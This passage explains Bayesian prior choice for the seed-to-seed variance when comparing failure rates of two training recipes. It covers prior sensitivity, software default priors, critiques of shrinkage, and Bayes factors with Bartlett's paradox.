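| Prior median for the seed SD (points) | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Posterior median | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| 95% of the posterior lies below | 1.02 | 1.95 |
| 95% interval for B's advantage (points) | 0.6 to 3.4 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
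| Probability that B is no safer | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Both priors are based on the same published measurement, but only one of the intervals excludes zero. The data pull both estimates down because the eight failure rates were close together. They could lower them much less for the rare-failure recipes, because B's four clean runs are consistent with any seed variance if the typical failure rate is low enough.

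Using a software package's default prior is still a choice of prior. *HiBayES* gives several standard deviations a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. In the earlier example with eight very uneven checkpoints, the seed effect was about 0.28 on that scale, and this prior gives only a 0.5% chance of a larger value. Priors can also be too wide. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) cites Gelman's warning that uniform priors can produce implausibly large variances when there are only about three groups.

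Critics object that these methods replace data with assumptions, and some evidence supports the objection. In the comparison of statistics packages, Bayesian estimates for small data sets depended heavily on the prior for the variance. Sterzinger and Kosmidis found that the default priors on fixed effects in the R package blme shrank the coral effects too much. The estimates also depended on which treatment was the baseline. The contrast between no defenders and both was 4.7 with one baseline and 5.8 with the other. In 10,000 simulated data sets, intervals from these priors contained the true effects too rarely. Sterzinger and Kosmidis propose a weaker penalty that gives the same contrast whichever baseline is used.

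Using a zero estimate for the seed variance is also an assumption, because it gives the standard error that a Bayesian would get if they were certain that retraining makes no difference. Few developers would defend that prior. Luettgau and colleagues argue that explicit priors at least let other researchers see and criticize the assumption, and recommend simulating data from the prior to check that it is reasonable.

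This reply justifies using a prior for the seed variance, but not relying on only one. If two defensible priors lead to different decisions, as in the table, the developer should report both results and train more seeds if the decision matters.

Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, are even more sensitive to the prior. For the team's data, the Bayes factor in favour of no seed variance is 2.3 with the prior centred on 0.7 points and 19 with the one centred on 2.1. The prior centred on larger seed effects gives stronger evidence for no seed variance because it predicted a much wider spread of failure rates than the team observed. As the prior becomes vaguer, the evidence for zero variance grows without limit, a result known as Bartlett's paradox.

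Vieira, Zhao and Mulder (2025), in *To Vary or Not To Vary*, avoid choosing this prior by hand. They test whether all the individual seed effects are zero, using the distribution of seed effects estimated from the data as the prior. The boundary also causes a problem here, because if the estimated variance is zero, their formula gives infinite support to the model with seed effects even though the data suggest the opposite. They therefore use the posterior mean of the variance, which is always above zero.
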